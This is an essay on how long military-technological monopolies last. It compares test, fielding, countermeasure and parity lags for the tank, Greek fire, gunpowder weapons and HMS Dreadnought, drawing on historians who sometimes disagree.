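# How Long Military-Technological Monopolies Last

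## What counts as a monopoly, and when does it end?

A military-technological monopoly is the period in which only one state, or one bloc of allied states, fields a working version of a weapon. The Byzantine Empire had one in Greek fire, a burning liquid that its ships sprayed at enemy fleets, and the United States had one in the atomic bomb and later in stealth aircraft. A monopoly ends when a rival copies the weapon or reinvents it. It can lose its value earlier if a rival learns to defeat the weapon without owning one. Some monopolies lasted months and others decades.

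Governments have a practical interest in how long a military-technological monopoly lasts. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, starts from the "third offset strategy", a Pentagon plan, estimated to cost at least $18 billion in its first five years, to regain a technological edge. Brow asks how long such an edge could reasonably last. People who expect one country to pull ahead in artificial intelligence are asking the same question.

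Historians can correctly give different lengths for the same monopoly, depending on which event they time. For example, they can say that the first tanks put Britain ahead of Germany for seven months, eighteen months or more than two years.

### Four lags and a demonstration

The test lag is the time between the leader's first successful test and the first by a rival. It measures how far behind the rival's engineers were, but it is little help in judging a war because an undeployed prototype poses no military threat.

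The fielding lag is the time between the leader's first unit entering service and the first rival's. During that time the leader can go to war with the weapon and know that the enemy has none. That is what most people mean by a monopoly, so the fielding lag is the best single measure of one. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg's slides for a 2024 MIT course, includes a hypothesis from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who wrote a much-cited book on how military innovations spread, that first movers gain relative power in proportion to the length of their monopoly.

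The parity lag is the time until a rival has the weapon in comparable quality and numbers. Planners need this measure to know how long the leader will outgun everyone else. The lag can continue for years after the monopoly ends.

The countermeasure lag is the time from a weapon's first combat use until a rival has a working means of defeating it. A commander can use it to judge how long the weapon will stay effective. A rival can end that effectiveness without building the weapon itself. Lin-Greenberg lists countering another state's innovation as one possible response, along with adopting it, finding allies and staying neutral.

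A rival usually starts serious work at the demonstration point, when use or a public test shows that a weapon works. Brow, following Horowitz, treats this as the normal start of a weapon's spread, because other states then know at least that the weapon is feasible and must decide whether it threatens them enough to respond. Spies can alert a rival earlier, and the leading state can choose when to demonstrate the weapon. Montgomery (2019), of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argues that states sometimes need to deliberately show a capability, because outsiders find military strength hard to gauge and a weapon will not deter a rival who doubts it. Secrecy therefore protects a monopoly but can also keep it from deterring rivals.

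### Timing the tank

British engineers developed the tank in near-total secrecy. They built a first prototype, "Little Willie", in August and September 1915 and completed a better one, "Mother", in January 1916 (Kennedy 2016, *Tanks and Tank Warfare*). According to the National Army Museum, the first production tanks, the Mark I, arrived in June 1916. The army sent them into battle at Flers on the Somme on 15 September 1916.

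That was the demonstration point, and the British commander, Douglas Haig, chose it against advice. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* records that his staff wanted to wait until there were enough tanks for a mass attack. By the Tank Museum's count, 32 of the 49 tanks reached the start line and 18 went into action. The National Army Museum says 15 moved into no-man's-land. Kennedy says 31 crossed the German lines, but that looks like the number that reached the start line. The attack took two villages and advanced about 2,500 yards, which was enough to convince both sides of the tank's value. The British ordered 1,000 more tanks, and Germany set up a tank department the same month.

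The German A7V tank took a year and a half to reach the front. History of War's *A7V Battle Tank (Germany)* dates the proposal to the end of 1916 and the prototype to the middle of 1917. Spartacus Educational's *Schwerer Kampfwagen A7V* dates the first demonstration to the spring of 1917, the first finished tanks to October, and the first action, at St Quentin, to 21 March 1918.

German soldiers had other ways to fight tanks long before that. The Mark I's armour stopped rifle bullets, but a direct hit from a high-explosive shell could wreck it, and the German army already had plenty of field guns. *Anti-Tank Weapons in the First World War* (Andrew, 2016) describes what the infantry added. Riflemen found that an ordinary bullet, loaded back to front over extra powder, knocked splinters off the inside of the plate. In April or May 1917 the army issued the K bullet, a purpose-made armour-piercing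 round. At Messines that June it failed against the new Mark IV tank, because the British had expected such a round and thickened the armour. A 13 mm anti-tank rifle followed in April 1918. In British tests, its bullet went through 28 mm of plate at 45 metres, about twice the thickest armour on a Mark IV.

These dates give the following lags.

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Little Willie, September 1915, or Mother, January 1916 | A7V prototype, spring or mid-1917 | about 15 to 21 months |
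| Fielding | Mark I at Flers, 15 September 1916 | A7V at St Quentin, 21 March 1918 | 18 months |
| Countermeasure | Flers | Field guns, at once; K bullet, April or May 1917; anti-tank rifle, April 1918 | 0, 7 to 8, or 19 months |
| Parity | Flers | None by the Armistice of 11 November 1918 | more than 25 months |

The test lag is a range because the sources disagree about the German prototype and because a "successful test" can be defined in more than one way. In History Answers' *Dan Snow on the Trials and Tribulations*, an interview with the historian, Snow dates Little Willie's successful trial to the autumn of 1915, but the army went to war in the design that followed it. For the first 8 to 12 of the 15 to 21 months, Germany had seen no tank in action, and a German prototype followed only 7 to 9 months after Flers. British secrecy therefore accounted for a large part of the test lag,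 and Haig ended that secrecy in a single morning by sending a few dozen unreliable machines into action. That may not have been a mistake, because his crews and designers learned things on the Somme that they could not have learned in England.

The fielding lag is firmer. Counting from first deliveries (June 1916 to October 1917) instead of first battles shortens it only to 16 months. The gap between first delivery and first use could be far larger for a weapon that isn't used in combat, so both sides should be dated by the same rule. The length of the monopoly depends more on who counts as a rival. France sent its first tanks into action at Berry-au-Bac on 16 April 1917, seven months after Flers, so Britain was no longer the sole possessor by then. Kennedy notes that the two countries had experimented with their first designs simultaneously. The French tanks did not change the length of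 the monopoly over Germany, which the two allies held together until March 1918.

Of the four, the countermeasure lag is the hardest to pin down. By Andrew's dates, the K bullet worked for a month or two. Arnold Blumberg, in a popular history for the Warfare History Network, writes that new British plate stopped the K bullet as early as March 1917, before the army issued it by Andrew's account. If Blumberg is right, front-line troops were firing the round at tanks within six months of Flers. On either account, the British lost their advantage and then regained it. The ordinary 77 mm field gun, fired at point-blank range, destroyed most tanks and needed no development. By mid-1917 the Germans had also formed fifty special batteries of these guns on low mounts, and they probably withdrew them all by the end of the year. The German commander Erich Ludendorff reasoned that machine guns with armour-piercing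 ammunition and the regular artillery could manage without them.

On 20 November 1917, the British attacked at Cambrai with over 400 Mark IVs and drove a salient eight kilometres deep at a fraction of the usual casualties. German guns could destroy tanks throughout the war, but they could not make them useless. If "a working means of defeating the weapon" is read strictly, Germany never had one, so the countermeasure lag has no end date either.

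Germany never came near parity in tanks. It completed twenty A7Vs against the Allies' more than 6,000 tanks, and it filled out its units with captured British ones. Kennedy attributes this as much to choice as to inability, because the A7V performed poorly and the Germans could not justify spending scarce men and materials on it. A long parity lag may therefore mean either that a rival could not match a weapon or that it chose to spend its resources elsewhere.

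### The weapon, the system and the lead

At Flers Britain had a monopoly of tanks but got rather little from it. William Dawson, a gunner who was there, recalled "little or no co-operation between the infantry and the tanks", and the Tank Museum describes men who were poorly briefed and had never been in battle. By Cambrai the British had changed both the tank and how they used it, massing tanks under a plan that coordinated them with infantry and artillery.

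A weapon can appear before the system that makes it useful, meaning the tactics, training, organisation and supporting arms around it. The tank entered service in September 1916, but tank warfare as a system arrived some fourteen months later, if Cambrai is the right marker. The Armistice came before Germany could attempt a tank attack on that scale.

The gap between the two is wider for aircraft carriers, an example Horowitz and Shira Pindyck use in an article summarised in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022). Britain had the first carrier, HMS Furious, in 1917. The useful idea came from planning between the wars, when American naval officers began to think of the carrier as a mobile airfield instead of a spotter for the battleships' guns, and Japan reached a similar view. Britain therefore had a monopoly if the innovation dates from the ship, but there may never have been one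 if it dates from the idea.

The British navy's experience also shows how a monopoly differs from a lead. A monopoly ends on the day a rival fields a working version, however bad, while a lead is a matter of degree and can outlast the monopoly or vanish. The Allies lost their monopoly on tanks on 21 March 1918, when Germany fielded a handful of A7Vs, but they kept a lead of roughly 300 to 1 in total production. The Royal Navy, by contrast, lost its early lead in carriers. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the British, American and Japanese navies all had similar technology within reach, but the Royal Navy failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine to it.

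An advantage is always held over a particular rival. Brow tells budget planners that a lead over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to get and lasts longer than one over a rival with similar laboratories and factories. Figures for how long a lead lasts are close to meaningless if they leave out the rival.

### Which cases to count

A base rate is how often something has happened, or how long it has taken, across past cases of the same kind. Someone estimating how long the next monopoly will last can start with the typical length of earlier ones and then adjust for how the new weapon differs. The past cases are called the reference class, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases are included.

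According to Lin-Greenberg, Horowitz defines a "major military innovation" as a major change in the conduct of warfare that is relevant to leading militaries and designed to make them more efficient at turning their capabilities into power. The definition in Horowitz's article with Pindyck, quoted in The World, omits the word "major" and the reference to leading militaries. Neither definition sets a threshold. Other scholars look for a restructuring of the armed forces or a change in how planners picture the next war, and one scholar may count as an innovation what another considers an adaptation or nothing new.

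Some of the choices are hard to defend except as convenience. The definitions refer to what a change was designed to do, but researchers mostly study changes that did improve fighting. Leaving out the failures probably tilts the sample towards weapons that rivals had good reason to copy. The unit of counting also varies. Horowitz and Pindyck's list of innovations includes the mass conscription of revolutionary France, which rivals could not capture and take apart as they could a weapon.

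Careful researchers can choose almost entirely different cases. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) has chapters on carrier warfare, nuclear weapons, battlefleets and suicide terrorism, while Brow studies early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth. Only nuclear weapons appear in both. Brow excludes cases from before the Second World War, arguing that governments then began to direct and fund military science on a new scale. Just before the war, the US federal government was spending more on agricultural research than on national security research. This cutoff makes sense for forecasting a modern state-funded project, but it leaves only three cases and excludes the tank.

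A case is censored if observation stopped before the monopoly ended, so that only its minimum length is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three monopolies lasted two, four and six years and a fourth has run for twenty years and is still going. Leaving out the fourth gives an average of four years, and treating it as if it ended today gives eight. The true average is more than eight, but nobody can yet say by how much. Both methods make monopolies look shorter than they are, and the error is worst when the longest ones are still running. Survival models are statistical techniques that account for censored cases, and an appendix to Horowitz's book applies one to the spread of nuclear weapons.

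The tank's parity lag is censored at 25 months, because the war ended before Germany reached parity. Standard methods for censored data assume that observation stopped for reasons unrelated to the lag. That assumption fails here, because the shortage of men and materials that helped end the war was also why Germany had built only twenty tanks.

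## How long were Greek fire and gunpowder artillery kept from rivals?

Byzantium, the eastern Roman Empire ruled from Constantinople, first used Greek fire in the 670s and kept using it for about five centuries. Nobody has proved that any rival ever fielded the same weapon. In China, an enemy of the Song dynasty was throwing gunpowder bombs back within a year of first facing them, but the gun did not appear in Europe for another two centuries. The records are thin in both cases, and the lags change by decades or centuries depending on which chronicler one believes.

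### Greek fire in the chronicles

The usual origin story of Greek fire comes from Theophanes the Confessor, a monk who wrote in the early ninth century. In the passage quoted by Kokoszko and Leszka in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, an architect called Kallinikos fled from Syria to the Byzantines and made a "naval fire" that burnt Arab ships with their crews. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, puts the battle at Cyzicus around 673, some 140 years before Theophanes wrote. Theophanes's dates don't quite fit together, because he has Byzantine warships carrying siphons, the tubes that sprayed the liquid, in 671–672, apparently before Kallinikos had contributed anything. Charles takes this to mean that Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon.

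The emperor Constantine VII, who reigned from 913 to 959, wrote in a manual of policy that an angel had revealed Greek fire to Constantine the Great, more than three centuries before Kallinikos. He insisted that it be "manufactured among the Christians only and in the city ruled by them", and warned that fire from heaven had consumed a military governor who betrayed the secret. The account is worthless as a history of chemistry, but it is good evidence that Byzantine policy was to make the weapon in one city and ban its export on religious grounds. It also implies that the court believed at least one official had given the secret away.

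Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls Greek fire "the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world". According to Theophanes, Byzantium got the formula from a refugee named Kallinikos. Roland leaves open who Kallinikos was, how he came by the formula and why he offered it.

### What historians have reconstructed

Nearly everything written about how Greek fire worked is modern reconstruction. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that it was based on petroleum and had nothing to do with gunpowder. Historians once suspected that it contained saltpetre, the ingredient that makes gunpowder burn so fast, because the chroniclers describe thunder and smoke. Kokoszko and Leszka reply that there is no evidence of saltpetre in Europe or the Near East before the thirteenth century.

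In one reconstruction, a crew heated the oil in an airtight tank over a brazier, raised the pressure with a pump, opened a valve and lit the jet as it left a swivelling nozzle. Haldon tested a device of this kind in 2002, and it threw a flame of more than 1,000°C about 15 metres. The Greek historian Theodoros Korres thinks the Byzantines instead used catapults to throw pots of Greek fire.

If the siphon version is correct, a rival needed more than a recipe to copy the weapon. It required light crude oil, which the Byzantines got from seeps on the north-eastern coast of the Black Sea and probably had to collect before its more flammable parts evaporated. The rival also needed resin to thicken the oil, tight metalwork, a suitable ship and a crew that knew the right temperature and pressure. Historians commonly infer that the Byzantines divided this knowledge, so that the men who worked the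 siphons did not know the mixture and those who made the mixture could not build a siphon. That would explain why enemies made so little use of what they captured, but the captures are also much of the evidence that the knowledge was divided.

### What the Bulgars captured in 812

The best-documented capture came in the autumn of 812. Krum, the ruler of the Bulgars, laid siege to Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea, in the middle of October. According to the Prosopography of the Byzantine Empire's *Krum 1*, a fugitive engineer helped him to take the city, and the news reached Constantinople on 5 November. Theophanes counts 36 brass siphons in the loot, with a considerable quantity of the liquid. (The Prosopography places the find at both Mesembria and the nearby town of Debelton, while Kokoszko and Leszka read Theophanes as meaning Mesembria alone.)

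Georgi Nikolov, a Bulgarian historian, has cautiously argued that the Bulgars learned the secret of Greek fire by capturing Mesembria. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree. The siphons were heavy ship's equipment, and the Bulgars had no navy. No surviving text has them using anything like a siphon for roughly 170 years afterwards. Modern scholars have struggled to rebuild the device even with the sources, so captors without a trained operator would probably have failed too. The Bulgars could have identified the liquid's main ingredients by sight or smell, but not the proportions. Mesembria probably held only a stock of ready-made fire, with nobody there who knew how to make more.

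Much of this is an argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and that documents do not carry. The case supports this plausible argument less well than it seems to. The Bulgars had no navy, which would explain why they never used the siphons even if they had understood every detail. Krum also had little time, since he died in April 814 while gathering siege engines for an attack on Constantinople. The lack of any mention in the texts is some evidence, but Byzantines wrote most of them.

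The first possible Bulgar use of Greek fire was at the fortress of Moria, sometime between 986 and 1016, when the defenders burnt the timber inside a Byzantine siege wall. The Byzantine writer Kekaumenos lists torches, resin and "fire-throwers" among their equipment. Nobody knows what the fire-throwers were, and Kokoszko and Leszka point out that carrying resin separately suggests ordinary arson.

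### Did the Arabs have it?

The Arabs are more likely to have copied Greek fire. They had oil, fleets and their own troops who threw pots of burning naphtha. They captured a complete Byzantine fire ship in 827, and in the following decade a Byzantine officer in Sicily named Euphemios allegedly passed them the secret. Historians disagree on whether the Arabs ever mounted a working siphon on a ship.

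Vassilios Christides is sure that Arab warships had the full equipment for Greek fire by the tenth century. In *The Odyssey of the Andalusian Conquerors of Crete*, he quotes an Arabic account by Ibn Hayyan of a raid from Almería, in Muslim Spain, on the land of the Franks, in which twenty of the forty ships carried Greek fire and its implements. He names Roland as an example of the scholars who, in his view, paradoxically insist on a lasting Byzantine secret. He also says the main Arab warship had a siphon as early as about 800. *The Cycle of the Arab-Byzantine Struggle in Crete* adds that Arabic sources describe and picture many fire-throwers, and that Haldon left them out of his study.

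A ninth-century Latin manuscript, now at Wolfenbüttel in Germany, is stronger evidence that the Arabs had Greek fire than historians usually allow. Kokoszko and Leszka cite it to show that Greek fire contained naphtha, but it also describes Saracens, the usual Latin name for Arabs, building a furnace at the front of a ship and squirting the burning mixture through a bronze tube. Taken at face value, this is an Arab siphon within about two centuries of the first Byzantine one. The counterargument is that medieval writers used names for incendiaries loosely, and that Ibn Hayyan's fire ships could have carried naphtha pots and catapults rather than siphons. Kokoszko and Leszka add that even if the Arabs knew the weapon, they would have used it far less well.

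The fielding lag depends on which evidence is accepted. Counted from 673, it is about 130 years if Christides is right about the ships of 800, about 160 if Euphemios delivered the secret, and between 230 and 330 if the first sound evidence is the tenth-century fleet. If no rival ever had a true siphon, the case is censored at more than 500 years.

The weapon lost much of its value sooner than that. It needed calm water and a favourable wind, and enemy captains learned to stay out of its short range and to cover their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. Charles lists an attack on a Pisan fleet in 1099 as one of its last recorded uses at sea, and also lists its use on land against the Normans in 1108. By the time of the Fourth Crusade, which sacked Constantinople in 1204, mentions of it were becoming rare. The empire had lost territory near the oil and had let its fleet decline. Charles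 writes that the recipe died with the empire in 1453, but Kokoszko and Leszka allow that the Byzantines may have forgotten it by the early 1200s. If so, limiting the recipe to a few people also made it easier to lose.

### Gunpowder inside China

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. The oldest surviving military recipes are in the *Wujing Zongyao*, a manual that Song officials compiled in 1044. Its three recipes are all for bombs thrown by catapult, which mostly burned or smoked because they contained too little saltpetre to explode with much force. The surviving copies are centuries younger than the original, so the date of the recipes is somewhat uncertain.

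No rival seriously tested the Song lead for eighty years after 1044. The Jurchen people of Manchuria, whose Jin state was ten years old, invaded in 1125 and twice besieged the Song capital, Kaifeng, in 1126. The defenders threw "thunderclap bombs" in the first siege. In the second, that winter, the Jin threw gunpowder bombs too. They had overrun Song cities and could draw on Song craftsmen.

Song soldiers kept developing new weapons, and at the siege of De'an in 1132 they used fire lances, bamboo tubes that shot burning powder at close range. But the Song no longer always led their rivals. In 1221 the Jin attacked the Song city of Qizhou with iron-cased bombs that exploded violently, and in 1232 they used similar bombs against the Mongols at Kaifeng. The Mongols conquered the Jin, then the Song, and took over the workshops of both. They threw bombs at Japanese warriors in 1274, and divers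 have found ceramic shells where the second Mongol invasion fleet sank in 1281.

### The routes west

Arabic texts show that gunpowder came from China. Ibn al-Baytar, a botanist who died in 1248, gave "Chinese snow" as a name for saltpetre. Around 1280 the Syrian Hasan al-Rammah wrote down dozens of gunpowder recipes, several with Chinese names. In Europe, the English friar Roger Bacon described a firecracker in 1267, and the *Liber Ignium*, a Latin collection of fire recipes, included gunpowder by about 1300.

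Haldon finds no evidence of any gunpowder weapon, as distinct from a recipe or a toy, in the western world before the fourteenth century. The first good evidence is from 1326, when Florence ordered metal cannon and iron balls, and an English manuscript by Walter de Milemete included a picture of a vase-shaped gun shooting a large arrow.

Historians have argued for decades about whether the Mongols carried knowledge of gunpowder west. One reason to think they did is that the Arabic and Latin recipes appeared soon after the Mongol conquests. Another is the Persian historian Juvayni's report that in the 1250s the Mongol prince Hülegü brought a thousand households of Chinese catapult men, naphtha throwers and crossbowmen to his war in the Middle East. Iqtidar Alam Khan and Stephen Haw have both argued that such specialists brought gunpowder with them.

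Kate Raphael, who examined Mongol sieges along the Euphrates between 1260 and 1312, found no sign that the Mongols used gunpowder there. The presence of naphtha throwers is not evidence of gunpowder. Ibn al-Baytar already used a name for saltpetre that linked it to China before Hülegü set out, which suggests that merchants brought knowledge of it ahead of the army, although earlier Mongol campaigns had reached Iran by 1220. Gunpowder could also have reached Europe in other ways. Bacon knew the report of William of Rubruck, a friar who had visited the Mongol court in the 1250s, but nobody can show that Rubruck carried a recipe. Gunpowder did come from China, and Mongol rule probably made its spread easier, but the idea that a Mongol army carried it west remains a guess.

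The gun itself is harder to trace. Archaeologists date a bronze hand gun from Manchuria to no later than 1288, and one from Shangdu, the Mongol summer capital, has an inscription of 1298. Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, believed that a stone carving of 1128 at Dazu, in western China, shows a demon holding a vase-shaped gun, but other scholars doubt it. Early European guns had the same shape, which Needham took as a sign that Europeans had copied a Chinese gun instead of inventing their own from the powder. His argument is reasonable but doesn't prove copying, because any founder worried about a gun bursting will thicken the metal around the charge.

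The spread is still less certain in the Islamic world. Ahmad al-Hassan claimed that the Mamluks, the rulers of Egypt, fired hand guns at the Mongols in 1260. His evidence comes from later treatises, and David Ayalon, the leading historian of Mamluk firearms, found no secure evidence of their use before the 1360s.

### Orban at Constantinople

By the fifteenth century European founders were casting enormous guns. Brunswick had one in 1411 that fired stones weighing several hundred kilograms. The Ottomans also had cannon, which they used in a failed siege of Constantinople in 1422, but none that could breach the city's walls.

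The Greek historian Doukas tells how the Ottomans got a gun to use against the walls of Constantinople. Orban, a Hungarian founder, first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who promised him a small wage and did not pay even that. Orban then went to Sultan Mehmed II, who asked whether he could cast a gun strong enough for the city's walls. Orban said he could, and Mehmed gave him so much that, in Doukas's opinion, a quarter of it would have kept him in the emperor's service. The gun was ready in about three months. Teams of oxen dragged it from Adrianople to Constantinople, which fell on 29 May 1453 after a siege of less than eight weeks.

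The Ottomans already had cannon, but Orban brought the skill to make larger ones. Gábor Ágoston, a historian of Ottoman weaponry, counts him among the many European founders who worked for the sultans alongside Ottoman ones. The lag in very large guns, from Brunswick to Adrianople, was therefore at most 42 years, and it ended within months of Mehmed hiring Orban. The Byzantines had not needed to worry about rivals hiring experts while only their own workmen knew how to make Greek fire. Émigré experts also appear in several modern cases.

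### European guns return to Asia

When Portuguese ships reached southern China in 1517, they carried a light gun that loaded at the breech from removable chambers, so a crew could fire several shots quickly. The Chinese named it *folangji*, after their word for Franks. Ming coastal forces fought the Portuguese near Canton in 1521 and 1522. Their commander, Wang Hong, obtained the design partly from Chinese men who had worked for the Portuguese, and sent captured guns to the court. By 1524 an arsenal in Nanjing was making copies, and by the end of the decade the Ming had ordered thousands for the northern frontier. The design may have arrived earlier, since in 1519 a friend of the general Wang Yangming sent him a model of a folangji for use against a rebel prince. Some historians think traders had already brought it from Southeast Asia.

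The Japanese copied firearms more quickly. According to the *Teppōki*, a chronicle of 1606, Portuguese travellers landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and the young lord Tokitaka bought two matchlock arquebuses from them. His smith copied the barrel but could not close the breech, because he did not know how to cut the screw thread for the plug. The next year a Portuguese smith came and showed him. Within about another year the islanders had made several dozen guns. In 1575 Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who was then uniting Japan, used one to three thousand arquebuses at the battle of Nagashino.

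The *Teppōki* was written sixty years later for Tokitaka's heirs, and it emphasizes their family's importance. The firearms historian Udagawa Takehisa thinks that traders and pirates brought guns from Southeast Asia to several places at about the same time. That would change who deserves the credit, but it would hardly change how quickly guns spread.

| Step | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
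| Gunpowder bombs, Song to Jin | 1044 recipes, or first siege of Kaifeng, early 1126 | Second siege, winter 1126–27 | 82 years, or under one |
| Gunpowder recipes, China to the Arabs and Europe | 1044 | Bacon, 1267; al-Rammah, about 1280 | about 220 to 240 years |
| Guns, China to Europe | 1288 or 1298; 1128 if the Dazu carving shows a gun | Florence, 1326 | 28 to 38 years, or 198 |
| Very large guns, Europe to the Ottomans | Brunswick, 1411 | Adrianople, 1453 | at most 42 years |
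| Breech-loading guns, Portugal to China | First contact, 1517 | 1519 to 1524 | 2 to 7 years |
| Arquebuses, Portugal to Japan | First contact, 1543 | 1544 or 1545 | 1 to 2 years |

Most of the spread in the table comes from measuring the lag from two different starting points. Measured from contact, the lag was between a few months and seven years, whereas measured from invention it was decades or centuries, most of which passed before the rival had seen the weapon. European soldiers had carried matchlocks since about the 1470s, so Europe fielded them some seventy years before Japan, but the two had no contact for about sixty-eight of those years.

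### Why Europe pulled ahead

Even if Chinese and Japanese smiths could copy a European gun in a few years, that does not explain why Europe had the better gun first, or why it was ahead again by the nineteenth century. Three books from the past 25 years give competing answers.

Kenneth Chase, in *Firearms: A Global History to 1700* (2003), explains differences in how firearms developed by the enemies each region faced. Early guns were slow, heavy and inaccurate. They worked well against infantry and walls but poorly against horse archers, who could ride away. China's most dangerous enemies were steppe nomads, so its rulers had less reason to improve the gun. Western Europe and Japan were out of the nomads' reach and fought wars in which better guns were more useful.

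Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) explains the changing military balance between Europe and China mainly by how often states fought. In his account, Europe pulled ahead between about 1450 and 1550, after China's wars had become less frequent. China then caught up, and the two were roughly equal from about 1550 to 1700. The wide gap opened between about 1760 and 1839, when the Qing dynasty had no serious rival left. Andrade also suggests that the Chinese did not build wall-breaking cannon early on because their city walls were made of rammed earth, often more than ten metres thick, and early shot did little damage to them.

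In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economist Philip Hoffman treats war as a tournament between two rulers for a prize worth P. Each pays a fixed cost b to have an army, then chooses how much to spend on fighting. Raising a unit of resources costs the first ruler c₁ and the second, who is weaker at taxing, c₂. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If both fight, they spend P/(c₁ + c₂) in total, and the weaker ruler will fight only if P is at least b(1 + c₂/c₁)². With equal costs, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one ruler finds it nine times harder to raise resources, the prize must be worth at least a hundred times the fixed cost. If it is worth less, there is no war and neither ruler spends on fighting. Hoffman assumes that rulers improve weapons by using them, so progress depends on total spending. For gunpowder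 weapons to keep improving, rulers must also spend on those weapons in particular and be free to borrow each other's improvements. Hoffman argues that only western Europe met all these conditions for centuries.

The three accounts overlap a good deal and are hard to tell apart using China before 1600, which had both steppe enemies and long periods without a rival of its own size. The Ming order of folangji for the northern frontier fits Chase's account poorly, since the Ming wanted the new gun for use against nomads. Japan is a better test because it was as far from the steppe after 1600 as before, so on Chase's account its interest in guns should have lasted. Instead, Japanese gunmaking stagnated after the Tokugawa shoguns beat their last rivals in 1615, as Hoffman's model predicts and Andrade would also expect. Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks when an American squadron arrived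 in 1853.

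## How quickly did other navies match HMS Dreadnought?

Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which gave its name to later battleships of the same kind, on 2 December 1906. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, SMS Nassau, 34 months later, on 1 October 1909. The major navies of 1900 could learn about new designs without first obtaining an example, because their officers read one another's journals and their yards bought from some of the same engineering firms. American and Japanese designers had begun work on similar ships before they knew of the British one, so Britain's monopoly would probably not have lasted much longer even if Germany had done nothing.

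### What was new in the ship

According to Abbatiello's *Dreadnought, HMS*, a typical battleship around 1900 had four 12-inch guns in two turrets. It also had many smaller, faster-firing guns, which most admirals expected to decide a battle at close range.

By the early 1900s naval gunners expected to fight at about 6,000 yards. A shell took several seconds to fly that far, so gunners had to wait for the splash, correct their aim and fire again. Splashes from the smaller guns hid those from the big ones, and gunners could not be sure which gun had made which splash. A ship with guns of a single size could fire them together and correct from one group of splashes. Torpedoes could reach about 3,000 yards, and longer-ranged ones were being developed, so captains also wanted to fight from farther off, where medium guns could not pierce a battleship's armour.

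Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to either side, and no medium guns. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines instead of piston engines. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history website, the turbines were in many ways the more important change. They raised the speed from the usual 18 knots to 21 and saved about 1,000 tons.

HMS Dreadnought could fire twice as many 12-inch guns to one side as any older British or German battleship, and its extra speed might let its captain choose the range. This made older battleships less valuable, which hurt Britain most because it had the most of them. At the end of 1906 the Royal Navy had more than forty and Germany had about twenty. A rival could now challenge Britain by building new ships, without first matching its older fleet.

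Nobody knew how large the loss was. In 1903 war games at the US Naval War College, officers rated a ship with twelve heavy guns as worth three existing battleships. That rating is probably too high for Dreadnought, which could not fire all its guns to one side. The college also calculated in 1904 that three knots of extra speed would hardly matter, since a slower fleet could stay in range by turning in a tighter circle. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, thought speed did matter, because he believed it had let the Japanese admiral steam across the head of the Russian line at the battle of Tsushima in 1905.

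### Who had the idea first

In 1903 Homer Poundstone, an American lieutenant commander, published proposals for a battleship with twelve 11-inch guns. That October the US Navy's General Board asked its constructors to design a ship of this kind, and the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti described one in *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a widely read naval annual. The American constructors resisted for a year, arguing that light guns would still decide battles. Congress authorised two ships, South Carolina and Michigan, on 3 March 1905, seven months before British workers laid Dreadnought's keel.

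Japan started building even earlier, laying down Satsuma in May 1905. It planned to give the ship twelve 12-inch guns but could not get enough of them. It finished Satsuma with four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch guns, so the ship was not a true dreadnought. German designers had also been sketching ships with a single heavy calibre since about 1904.

| Ship | Design begins | Laid down | Commissioned | Months to build | Months after Dreadnought |
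|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Committee of January 1905 | 2 October 1905 | 2 December 1906 | 14 | – |
| Nassau | About 1904 | 22 July 1907 | 1 October 1909 | 26 | 34 |
| Michigan | Request of October 1903 | 17 December 1906 | 4 January 1910 | 37 | 37 |
| South Carolina | Request of October 1903 | 18 December 1906 | 1 March 1910 | 38 | 39 |
| Satsuma | 1904 | 15 May 1905 | 25 March 1910 | 58 | 40 |

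The American and Japanese ships are good evidence of independent invention, although designers in all these countries could read Cuniberti and studied the Russo-Japanese War. Dreadnought may also have hurried the Americans, who did not award the building contracts until July 1906, five months after its launch, but it cannot have given them the idea. Secrecy could therefore have protected the details of the British ship but not the principle.

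Much of Britain's lead came from how quickly it built Dreadnought. Fisher's committee settled the design between January and March 1905, and Portsmouth dockyard then built the ship in 14 months by stockpiling materials, using a few standard sizes of hull plate, and taking guns meant for two older battleships. Britain did not repeat this exceptional effort. Its next dreadnoughts, such as Temeraire and Superb, took about 28 months, slightly longer than Germany's Nassau. If Dreadnought had also taken 28 months, it would have entered service in early 1908, and the lag to Germany would have been about 20 months instead of 34.

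Britain also gained little from its lead while it lasted. The Admiralty thought the design too experimental to order more battleships of the type before Dreadnought had finished its trials in October 1906. The second one joined the fleet in February 1909, so for more than two years Britain's monopoly of dreadnought battleships consisted of a single ship, although three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but were faster and had thinner armour, began to join it in 1908.

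### What Germany already had

German industry already made most of what Nassau needed. Earlier German battleships carried four 28 cm (11-inch) guns from Krupp, the arms and steel firm, and Nassau carried twelve of a longer model. Britain and most other navies had adopted Krupp's method of hardening steel armour plate in the 1890s. By 1914 Germany made 17 million tons of steel a year, more than twice Britain's output. It had state dockyards and six large private yards, all with experience of big ships, although Britain's shipbuilding industry remained much larger.

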